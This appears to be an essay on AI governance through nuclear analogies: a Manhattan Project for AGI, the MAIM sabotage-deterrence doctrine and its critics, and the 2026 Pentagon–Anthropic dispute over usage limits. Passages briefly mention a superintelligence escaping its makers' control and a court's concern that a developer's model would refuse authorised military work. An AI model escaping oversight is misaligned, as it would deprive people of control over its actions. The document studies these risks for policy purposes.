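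Robichaud concludes that people who want to manage AI risk should not despair if the first rules are weak, because nuclear rules took three decades to become strong. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, it will fall more than 200-fold in five years, and rules that take thirty years to mature would come too late for any capability that exists today. Baker's advice fits this pace better. He recommends setting up a limited system early, with legal powers and inspection methods that governments could extend quickly once they were willing. The strongest nuclear inspections also grew out of weaker ones, but their designers had more time to find the gaps.

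## Deterrence by sabotage and the Manhattan Project model

A government that expects superintelligence within a few years may not want to wait for inspections and export rules to mature. Two proposals borrow nuclear-age strategies that require no foreign agreement. One is for the United States to build superintelligence first, as it did with the atomic bomb. The other is for great powers to threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close.

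### A new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the technology news site MeriTalk, this was the top recommendation of 32 in the commission's annual report. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains. The Washington Times (2024) summarised the aim as surpassing anything China has created.

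The commission wanted Congress to provide money and multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the effort a top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, also called AI "Manhattan Project 2", though using the slogan does not by itself commit anyone to action.

The recommendation is easy to act on as a spending plan, because Congress and the Pentagon have done such things before, but its goal is much vaguer. The Manhattan Project's engineers knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, whereas the recommendation includes no test for deciding when the country has acquired AGI. It also includes no rule for what to do if the system starts to look unsafe.

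The wartime project also began with its scientists' mistaken fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The German programme never came close. The commission may be making a similar mistake about China. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese officials' thinking describe a gradual contest, in which applying and spreading AI matters as much as having the best model. Those officials could come to see it as a race if the United States declared one.

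*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects that a crash programme assumes rivals will accept American dominance, or the risk that the Americans lose control of what they build. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but no way to bomb Los Alamos. China could see a vast American data centre from space and would have several ways to attack it.

### How the threat of sabotage is meant to work

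Hendrycks and colleagues propose an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues are Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they asked readers to imagine that Beijing had overtaken the American laboratories and was about to build AI that could improve itself. They expect that no American government would sit and wait, and that a Chinese government would not either if the roles were reversed.

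Their reasoning is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them. Rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would try to stop the project before it was finished. They would use increasingly severe measures:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
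2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with the training so that the finished model performs badly.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker disables a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that starts with the milder steps gives its rival a chance to back down and learns whether those steps are enough. The rival is supposed to be deterred because it expects the attacks to continue until its project fails, which would make a bid for dominance a waste of money.

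Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy targets. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. The original proposal would also put data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

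The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's centre, published praise of the strategy as the "most implementable approach yet". The praise is partly justified, because MAIM specifies what follows a breach and does not require other states' agreement. However, it is much less specific about the threshold for an attack and how a government would know that a rival had reached it.

### Where mutual assured destruction differs

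Under MAD, each side can absorb an all-out nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, because some of its weapons, such as those on submarines, will survive. Neither side can therefore gain by striking first. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses this logic, since it depends on successful first strikes.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response? | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
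| What can the other side see? | Missile launches and explosions | Buildings, chips and electricity use, but not algorithms |
| What survives a first strike? | Enough weapons to destroy the attacker | Perhaps little of the project, but all the victim's nuclear weapons |
| How does a state avoid being hit? | By not attacking | By giving up or slowing its own research |

In one respect MAIM is closer to MAD than Mazarr allows. Cold War strategists thought that protecting missiles was stabilising but protecting cities was destabilising, because a country that could shield its population might risk a war. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences for this reason in 1972. Under MAIM, data centres are left unprotected, as cities were under MAD. However, a state that leaves its cities exposed loses nothing unless a war begins, whereas an exposed data centre may be attacked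 in peacetime.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who can set off a crisis, because private companies run the leading American AI projects. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman warns that important military technology could develop without the US government's control or even knowledge. A company might then provoke a foreign attack before the government knew it had done anything provocative. Rehman suggests that Washington publicly declare some laboratories off limits to attack, which is nearly the opposite of leaving them exposed to sabotage.

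*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, including reliable retaliation and a clear idea of who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither. They say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid, and that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who was responsible.

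This answer is partly right, but unexplained failures make poor warnings. If engineers blame a failed training run on a software fault, they will fix the fault and start again. A rival can use the milder attacks to signal displeasure only if the victim recognises them as attacks and can guess who was responsible.

The answer also means that MAD's record of success is not evidence that MAIM would work. The relevant precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, and the targets, including Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The Kennedy administration considered destroying China's bomb programme before China's first test in 1964, but did not attack it. No state has bombed the weapons plants of an established nuclear power to preserve its own lead. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why governments have not already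 threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects, beyond restricting exports. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it does not object to MAIM's goal.

### A trigger that nobody can observe

The earlier cost-benefit test for policies also applies to sabotage. If an attack is sure to work, a state that considers only costs and benefits will attack a rival's project when

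*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is now the chance that the project leads to disaster or domination, *L* the resulting loss and *c* the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 10, the state should attack as soon as *p* exceeds 0.1. A radar operator can see a missile launch, but nobody can see a probability rise from 0.09 to 0.11.

At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would not have caused a catastrophe. Better evidence would help only if dangerous projects looked very different from harmless ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is close to superintelligence, and then sees the rival buying an unusual number of chips. If 80% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones would do this, the probability rises to about 17%. That is enough to justify an attack, although the project is still probably harmless.

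AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, uses a similar example, in which Washington mistakes Chinese preparations for a national cloud service for a sprint to superintelligence. He gives four reasons to expect errors:

- **Misleading signs.** Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to count than new algorithms, which may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors.
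- **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what had happened.
- **Dispersal.** Spies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites.
- **Espionage itself.** The spying needed to monitor a project could also steal its secrets, so the victim might treat it as part of the race.

Fear can also make the problem worse, because if each government thinks the other may be about to attack, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold still regards MAIM as a useful start and wants governments to track more signs and set clearer thresholds.

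Rehman compares this with the discovery of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles from the explosion, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. An AI system that became superintelligent would leave no fallout to detect. Rehman also expects people might take time to recognise superintelligence, especially if it did not resemble a human mind.

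Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. Frightened governments might attack too early even without MAIM, which at least adds warnings, discussions and verification. They are right that the doctrine did not create the danger. But they also hope that governments will accept sabotage as self-defence, which would reduce the diplomatic backlash against an attacker. If *c* fell from 10 to 5 as a result, a state would attack at a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and more of its attacks would be mistakes.

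### Drawing a red line

Governments could avoid estimating *p* if they agreed on a visible action that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. A rival would meet this condition if it set thousands of AI systems to work designing their successors with almost no human oversight.

MIRI thinks this line comes too late. An AI that can write software unsupervised may be only a short step from one that can do AI research unsupervised, and the step from there to a decisive weapon could also be short. A developer could approach the line gradually, automating a little more research each month, so that no single month's progress would justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Foreign governments would also struggle to judge a model's abilities, which its own developers often cannot predict.

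Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. The government could threaten something else instead, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI thinks states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

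Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence requires an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

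The example is of limited help because everyone would notice a national blackout, so only the response would be uncertain. With AI research, governments would also be unsure whether anyone had crossed the line. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, wrote in September 2026 that the industry had already entered a phase of "recursive self-improvement", with AI agents building the next generation of models. He may be overstating this, since human researchers still direct much of the work. But if well-informed people already disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, it is a poor trigger for an attack.

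### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely, and if someone corrupts a run, they can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Data centres with different hardware and owners would be harder to disable all at once. In the simulation exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. These exercises were few and only games, but no better record exists.

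If an attack would remove only a quarter of the danger, then with the earlier figures a state should not attack until *p* reaches 0.4. The threshold also depends on the type of attack. A covert cyberattack with a cost of 1 is worth trying once *p* reaches 0.04, but a missile strike with a cost of 30 is never worthwhile, because even if catastrophe were certain, an attack would justify a cost of at most 25. Rivals would therefore have reason to hack each other constantly but almost never to go further, much as in the exercises.

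The developer faces a different calculation. Suppose that success would bring it a gain of *G*, and that an attack would cost it *I* more than if it had never started. If the attack succeeds with probability *s*, the developer should go ahead unless

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *I*).

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 5, the threat can deter only if the attack has a better than 95% chance of succeeding. An attacker that also threatened the victim's economy or armed forces might raise the loss to 50, and a 67% chance would be enough. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from sabotaging AI projects towards punishing whole countries, which would be much more dangerous.

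Rehman, Mazarr and Karl Mueller made a similar objection in an earlier RAND critique. They argued that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage provides little reason to stop. They also doubted that either power could carry out the threat. As Mazarr recalls, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

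Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. This claim is more modest and easier to believe than the original one, that no power would dare bid for dominance. A policy that slows a project and reveals a rival's plans may be worth having, but a government could not rely on it to prevent superintelligence.

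### How much there is to fear

The case for attacking also depends on *L*, which some critics think the argument for MAIM exaggerates. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not abolish nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a much stronger economy and better conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear power.

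Rehman reaches a similar conclusion about submarines and mobile missiles. Better sensors might help an attacker find them, but AI would also help the defender produce false images and decoy submarines. He expects the advantage to shift back and forth between attacker and defender.

If Fearon is right, coming second in the race is unpleasant but survivable. With *L* at 20 and *c* still at 10, a state should attack only if *p* exceeds 0.5. But leaders act on what they believe, and Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of a disarming attack could prompt a war even if no such attack were possible. Fearon's argument also covers only what a state might do with AGI. It should not reassure anyone who thinks a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, since nuclear retaliation against the makers would achieve nothing.

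Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with sole access to superintelligence to invent weapons faster than anyone could respond. They concede that the United States and China may be only months apart, as Wildeford and Delaney argue, but think AI that recursively improves itself could turn those months into a lead no rival could overcome. Mazarr instead expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields and slowed by the time it takes to test discoveries and manufacture products. Nobody can settle this disagreement from nuclear history, because the bomb arrived all at once in 1945. Whether a short lead would become decisive depends on how fast AI can improve itself and how soon the results have practical effects outside the laboratory.

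### Brinkmanship

A threat to start a war that would kill both sides is hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how Cold War leaders could still put pressure on each other. In Kluth's retelling, two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, but either can make an accidental fire more likely, hoping the other gives way first. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

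The sequence of attacks in MAIM works the same way. A Chinese cyberattack on an American power station might lead to a nuclear war even if China had not decided to start one. If each exchange of attacks carried a 2% risk of a major war, ten exchanges would carry a risk of about 18%. The threat works because of this risk, so a government cannot eliminate the risk without making the threat ineffective.

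Kluth compares two games used to describe arms races. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who is sure the other will not swerve should swerve. Kluth thinks AI is more like Chicken, where the crash would be extinction.

Even the game of Chicken may be too optimistic a model. A driver who swerves is safe, but a country that stopped building superintelligence would still suffer if another country built one and lost control of it. This explains the appeal of MAIM, which would let a country sabotage a rival's project. Leaders who disagree about the danger also behave very differently, because one who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control expects to gain by continuing and sees no disaster to avoid.

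Kluth argues that the game metaphors no longer apply once AI models become players themselves, because the models do not necessarily share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. MAIM has a related gap, because a government can threaten another government with sabotage, but an AI system that had already escaped would have no reason to protect its former data centre.

### Resilience, détente or an earlier line

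Mazarr's own proposal is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse and protect their data centres, strengthen their infrastructure and prepare for AI-assisted terrorism. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

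These plans suit a gradual transition, and many of their measures would be useful anyway. But a well-protected data centre is harder to shut down from outside, even when its owner has lost control of the AI inside it. Promises not to attack would help most if the main danger were a war started in panic, and least if it were the AI itself.

Ferguson (2026), a historian writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, is more worried about China's next move. He compares the present American lead with the four years from August 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks Beijing may be considering a pre-emptive move, most plausibly against Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC. Without invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to resist. This would threaten the source of American computing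 power without attacking any American data centre, so a deterrence plan that covers only data centres would not address it.

Ferguson concludes that the two powers should move quickly to a new détente based on AI arms control. He draws on Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that nobody would believe a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons, because the risk of Armageddon was too great. The United States later adopted more limited military options and negotiated treaties. MAIM already includes limited options, but under that proposal treaties are something the threat of sabotage might eventually produce.

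MIRI would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. An attacker would then not have to guess how capable a model had become. But governments would have to give up some harmless and valuable uses of AI along with the dangerous ones. They would also have to act while superintelligence still seemed distant, when the case for risking a war over it would be hardest to make.

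## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: usefulness and ownership

A new Manhattan Project or a campaign of sabotage would put a government in charge of its country's most powerful AI. But in the United States, private companies own the leading models, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons to show how dangerous it could become. His critics now replied that no government would let a private company decide how to use a nuclear weapon.

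### Two limits and a designation

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic said in a later court petition that it had then agreed to drop all but two restrictions.

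Amodei (2026) defended both in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

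Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the department's terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and that no military contractor could do business with it.

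The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

More of the six questions can be answered for the two limits than for the open letters. It was clear who must refrain and from what, and Anthropic could respond to a breach by ending its service. The thresholds were less clear. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, asked what counts as autonomous or defensive, for example when a system protects something during an attack. The limits also applied to only one supplier. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement to let the department use its models in classified settings.

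### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". She struck down the designation the department had made under a law about adversaries who might compromise military systems.

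In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers manipulation of a system by "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and authorised.

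The dispute continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November the court had still not announced a decision, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

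The appeals court's reasoning depends on a difference between a model and a bomb. A manufacturer has no influence on when the military uses a warhead it has delivered, but a developer's training still shapes how a model behaves after delivery. The majority found that this training alone could constrain the department, even if Anthropic could no longer access the model. A government that buys AI therefore has a reason to care about the developer's values that it does not have when it buys weapons.

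### The comparison turned on its users

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made the case for state control most bluntly, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He claimed that international law means little because nobody can enforce it, so what a state may do depends on its power. The United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts, a company that controls it will have a power base that could rival the American military.

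Ben Thompson concluded that unless Anthropic left decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He did not want the company destroyed, and he acknowledged that current models are nowhere near rivalling the military. His argument is mainly a prediction about how states behave, and he distinguished it from Luckey's argument that elected leaders ought to control the armed forces.

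Others had already made similar arguments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that he could not imagine the US government letting a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, any more than it would have let Uber improvise an atomic bomb. a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* imagines a private company called McBombalds that has built the bomb, keeps its own arsenal and assures everyone that its executives can be trusted. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in which companies the government favours. Its thought experiment also goes further than the actual dispute, because McBombalds could attack people with its own weapons, whereas Anthropic declined to help a customer do two things.

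Ben Thompson's argument requires one company to have something the government cannot get elsewhere, though it doesn't require AI to have a scarce ingredient like plutonium, as the case for inspections does. In February 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers, and its actions are hard to reconcile with a belief that it faced a private nuclear power. A government in that position would presumably take control of the weapon. Hegseth did threaten to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from 1950, to force Anthropic to remove its limits, but he ended up excluding Claude. Amodei pointed out that the threats to compel Anthropic and to exclude it contradicted each other, since the first treated its product as essential and the second treated the company as a danger.

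Neither of Ben Thompson's outcomes has happened yet. Anthropic kept its limits and, according to Freedom Bunker, went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. This suggests that officials still saw Claude as a product they could replace, though they might act differently if one company's model were far ahead of the rest.

Anthropic's warnings have also been used against it in court. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and cited the company's own statements about the threat from frontier AI. The institute had objected to Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". The brief gives slight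 support to Landau-Taylor's claim that warnings encourage governments to take control of AI. However, the department's immediate complaint was about two contract clauses, and it could have made the same complaint about a supplier that never mentioned extinction.

Ben Thompson also used the nuclear comparison to argue against Amodei's support for restricting chip exports. China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips. If the United States cuts China off, China has less to lose by destroying TSMC, and if AI is as decisive as nuclear weapons, China might prefer that nobody had the chips. This is a real risk of export controls, but the argument leaves out other reasons for China not to attack, including a possible war with the United States.

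His position also has a tension. He thinks open-weight models are ultimately safer because the best defence against AI will be more AI, but few people would say the same about warheads. If AI were as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, publishing it would be harder to justify than leaving it with Anthropic. His two views are consistent only if defence keeps up with attack, and in that case the nuclear comparison is much weaker.

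### Factories and industrialisation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Ben Thompson within weeks in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He agreed that the Pentagon had every right to stop buying from Anthropic and said he would probably have done the same, because a military cannot depend on technology that a supplier may switch off. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the Starlink satellite service whenever Musk judged that Congress had not authorised a war. But Patel objected to the attempt to ruin a company for refusing the government's terms.

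Patel rejected the nuclear comparison because a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, with thousands of uses in every part of the economy. The industrial revolution also produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb. He argued that if military importance justified state control of AI, it would also have justified letting governments requisition any factory and destroy any firm that disobeyed. Free societies instead restricted particular weapons and uses. Patel would do the same for AI by banning destructive acts such as cyberattacks, and would also pass laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

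Patel's other reason was that Anthropic had about half a dozen competitors. He conceded that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, it should not be a private company. He and Ben Thompson agree on that principle but differ over whether one laboratory will get that far ahead. Patel's reply is convincing if the best laboratory's lead stays short. If AI starts to improve itself and one laboratory pulls away, his concession applies.

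The comparison with industrialisation explains well why a government shouldn't own all of AI, but it exaggerates how freely governments let industry develop. Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that President Truman could keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Patel is right that this law was for emergencies and didn't give the government a general right to run the economy, but someone who expects superintelligence soon may think an emergency is close.

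A ban on destructive uses also leaves a gap in addressing existential risk, because it works by catching or deterring people who choose to do harm. Loss of control is an accident during development or deployment, and it can happen without anyone choosing a destructive use. Industrial accidents are a closer parallel, and governments deal with those by regulating factories as well as their products.

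Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also compared AI to a factory. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026), Derek Thompson asked him why private companies should be allowed to build AI for profit if it is like nuclear weapons, which American law does not let them build. Clark answered that the factory makes cars, micro scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide which products may go on sale.

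Clark said Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology. The company used the results to keep dangerous nuclear knowledge out of its products. He said some things should belong only to the government. He placed advanced biology between those things and what can be released generally, because an ability that could greatly speed up research may be too dangerous to release to everyone but too valuable to give up.

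On this view, the nuclear analogy fits some of a model's abilities and is irrelevant to the rest. That is a reasonable answer to Derek Thompson, who had noted that people in the industry use the analogy for export controls and international cooperation but not for ownership. But a model's abilities come from the same set of weights, so they are harder to separate than a factory's production lines, which can be closed one at a time. Although Anthropic can train Claude to refuse requests and can monitor its customers, it cannot easily remove the understanding of chemistry that makes the model useful to a chemist.

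Clark's answer also leaves open who decides. He said companies should work with government to decide what goes on the market, yet Anthropic had just rejected a government's decision about its own use of AI. These positions are consistent if a company may always add restrictions to those the law imposes, but the Pentagon objected to that freedom.

### Who should control it

State control would answer the complaint that nobody elected Amodei. It would do less about the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, because the technical problem is the same whoever owns the laboratory. A government might slow down without worrying about investors, but it would still worry about China. Patel thinks nobody is qualified to manage the development of superintelligence, so finding fault with private companies does not show that the Pentagon or the White House would do better.

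Government ownership could also worsen mass surveillance, one of Anthropic's two concerns. Patel estimates that having AI watch every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming 100 million cameras, one image every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per image and a price of ten cents per million tokens. If prices fell tenfold annually, as he expects, the cost would be about $300 million two years later. He argues that, until now, the authorities' lack of staff to look at so much material has protected people more than the law has.

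Competition doesn't solve this problem. Patel expects open-weight models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, so the government could use those even if every leading company refused. He concludes that only laws and norms can prevent mass surveillance, and compares them to the norm against using nuclear weapons that developed after the Second World War. He can accept this comparison while rejecting the nuclear analogy on ownership, because a norm against an act doesn't depend on who makes the tools.

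Anthropic's safety roadmap suggests that the most advanced AI may need rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance than to those for software. Patel is more doubtful about safety regulation because he fears that a hostile administration could use vague terms such as "autonomy risk" to ban a model that refuses to help with surveillance. The dispute partly supports his fear, because the government used two laws not written for AI against an AI company within days. But it also shows that having no AI law gives little protection. A statute with narrow definitions and independent courts might restrain officials more than the broad procurement law that the appeals court upheld.

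Neither essay considers how the US divided ownership of nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that produced it. In 1954 it allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence but kept weapons in government hands. Private contractors and universities have run weapons laboratories and factories for the government. A similar division for AI would leave ordinary models to the market and put only the most dangerous projects under public ownership or close supervision. Congress could divide nuclear technology this way because it could distinguish power stations from weapons factories.

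### What a country gives up

Ownership matters so much because AI is useful, and usefulness is also the most serious objection to restraint. A country under an ally's protection can forgo nuclear weapons without losing much, but one that forgoes AI gives up economic growth, medical progress and military advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls his earlier hope that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI's wide usefulness makes it hard to restrain.

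The earlier cost-benefit test can express this, with the value a country forgoes, *V*, in place of the policy's cost. Restraint is worthwhile only if the risk avoided exceeds that value:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *V*.

*V* does not include anything that an ally supplies instead.

In this example, which uses invented figures, one unit is 1% of a year's national income, and a catastrophic war would cost 5,000 units, or fifty years of income. If forgoing the bomb lowers the chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points, it avoids an expected loss of 5 units. If the bomb is worth 10 units of security and an ally supplies 8 of them, the country gives up only 2 by forgoing it, so restraint is worthwhile. Without the ally, restraint isn't worthwhile because the country gives up all 10.

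Suppose AI would add one percentage point to annual growth. A country that did without it for ten years would lose about 1% of a year's income in the first year, 2% in the second and 10% in the tenth, for a total of 55 units. Medicine adds 5 units and military advantage adds 10, so *V* is 70. If *p* is 10% and other countries carry on, one country's restraint might remove only a twentieth of the risk. If all its rivals stopped too, restraint might remove half of the risk, and the 10 units for military advantage would disappear because no country would have gained one.

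| What the country forgoes | Risk avoided | Value forgone | Is restraint worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb, with an ally's protection | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| The bomb, without an ally | 5 | 10 | No |
| Advanced AI, alone | 25 | 70 | No |
| Advanced AI, together with its rivals | 250 | 60 | Yes |

With these figures, a country should stop alone only if it puts *p* above 28%, but should join a general halt if it puts *p* above 2.4%. Usefulness is therefore a strong argument against unilateral restraint and a weaker one against an agreement that others will keep. Usefulness also makes verification more important, because each country has more to gain by cheating than it would under a nuclear treaty.

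The argument also depends on the assumption that a country that does not build AI cannot use it. Many countries could rent access to someone else's models, much as they rely on someone else's nuclear weapons. If access supplied 80% of the growth and medical benefits, a country that stopped alone would give up 22 units of value instead of 70, just below the 25 units of risk avoided. But a government might hesitate to depend on a foreign supplier. The Pentagon had a contract, other suppliers and the power to punish Anthropic, and still could not get the terms it wanted. A small country would have much less influence.

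### Giving up only the most dangerous part

The best reply to the usefulness argument is that governments could prohibit only the next and most dangerous increase in capability while hospitals, offices and laboratories continued to adopt existing models. The relevant *V* is then the extra value of that increase, which may be a small part of AI's total value.

Suppose 90% of the growth and medical benefits come from AI below the prohibited level, and nearly all the risk comes from AI above it. A joint halt above that level then gives up 6 units of benefit instead of 60, and removes 45% of the risk instead of 50%. It is worthwhile if *p* exceeds about 0.27%. Even the skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median estimate for extinction was 0.38%, should accept it if they shared the other assumptions.

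Nuclear technology supports this reply. Critics who say that AI is more useful than nuclear weapons are comparing all of AI with only the destructive part of nuclear technology. Reactors also produce electricity and medical isotopes, and it would have been much harder to persuade countries to join the NPT if it had required them to give those up along with nuclear explosives.

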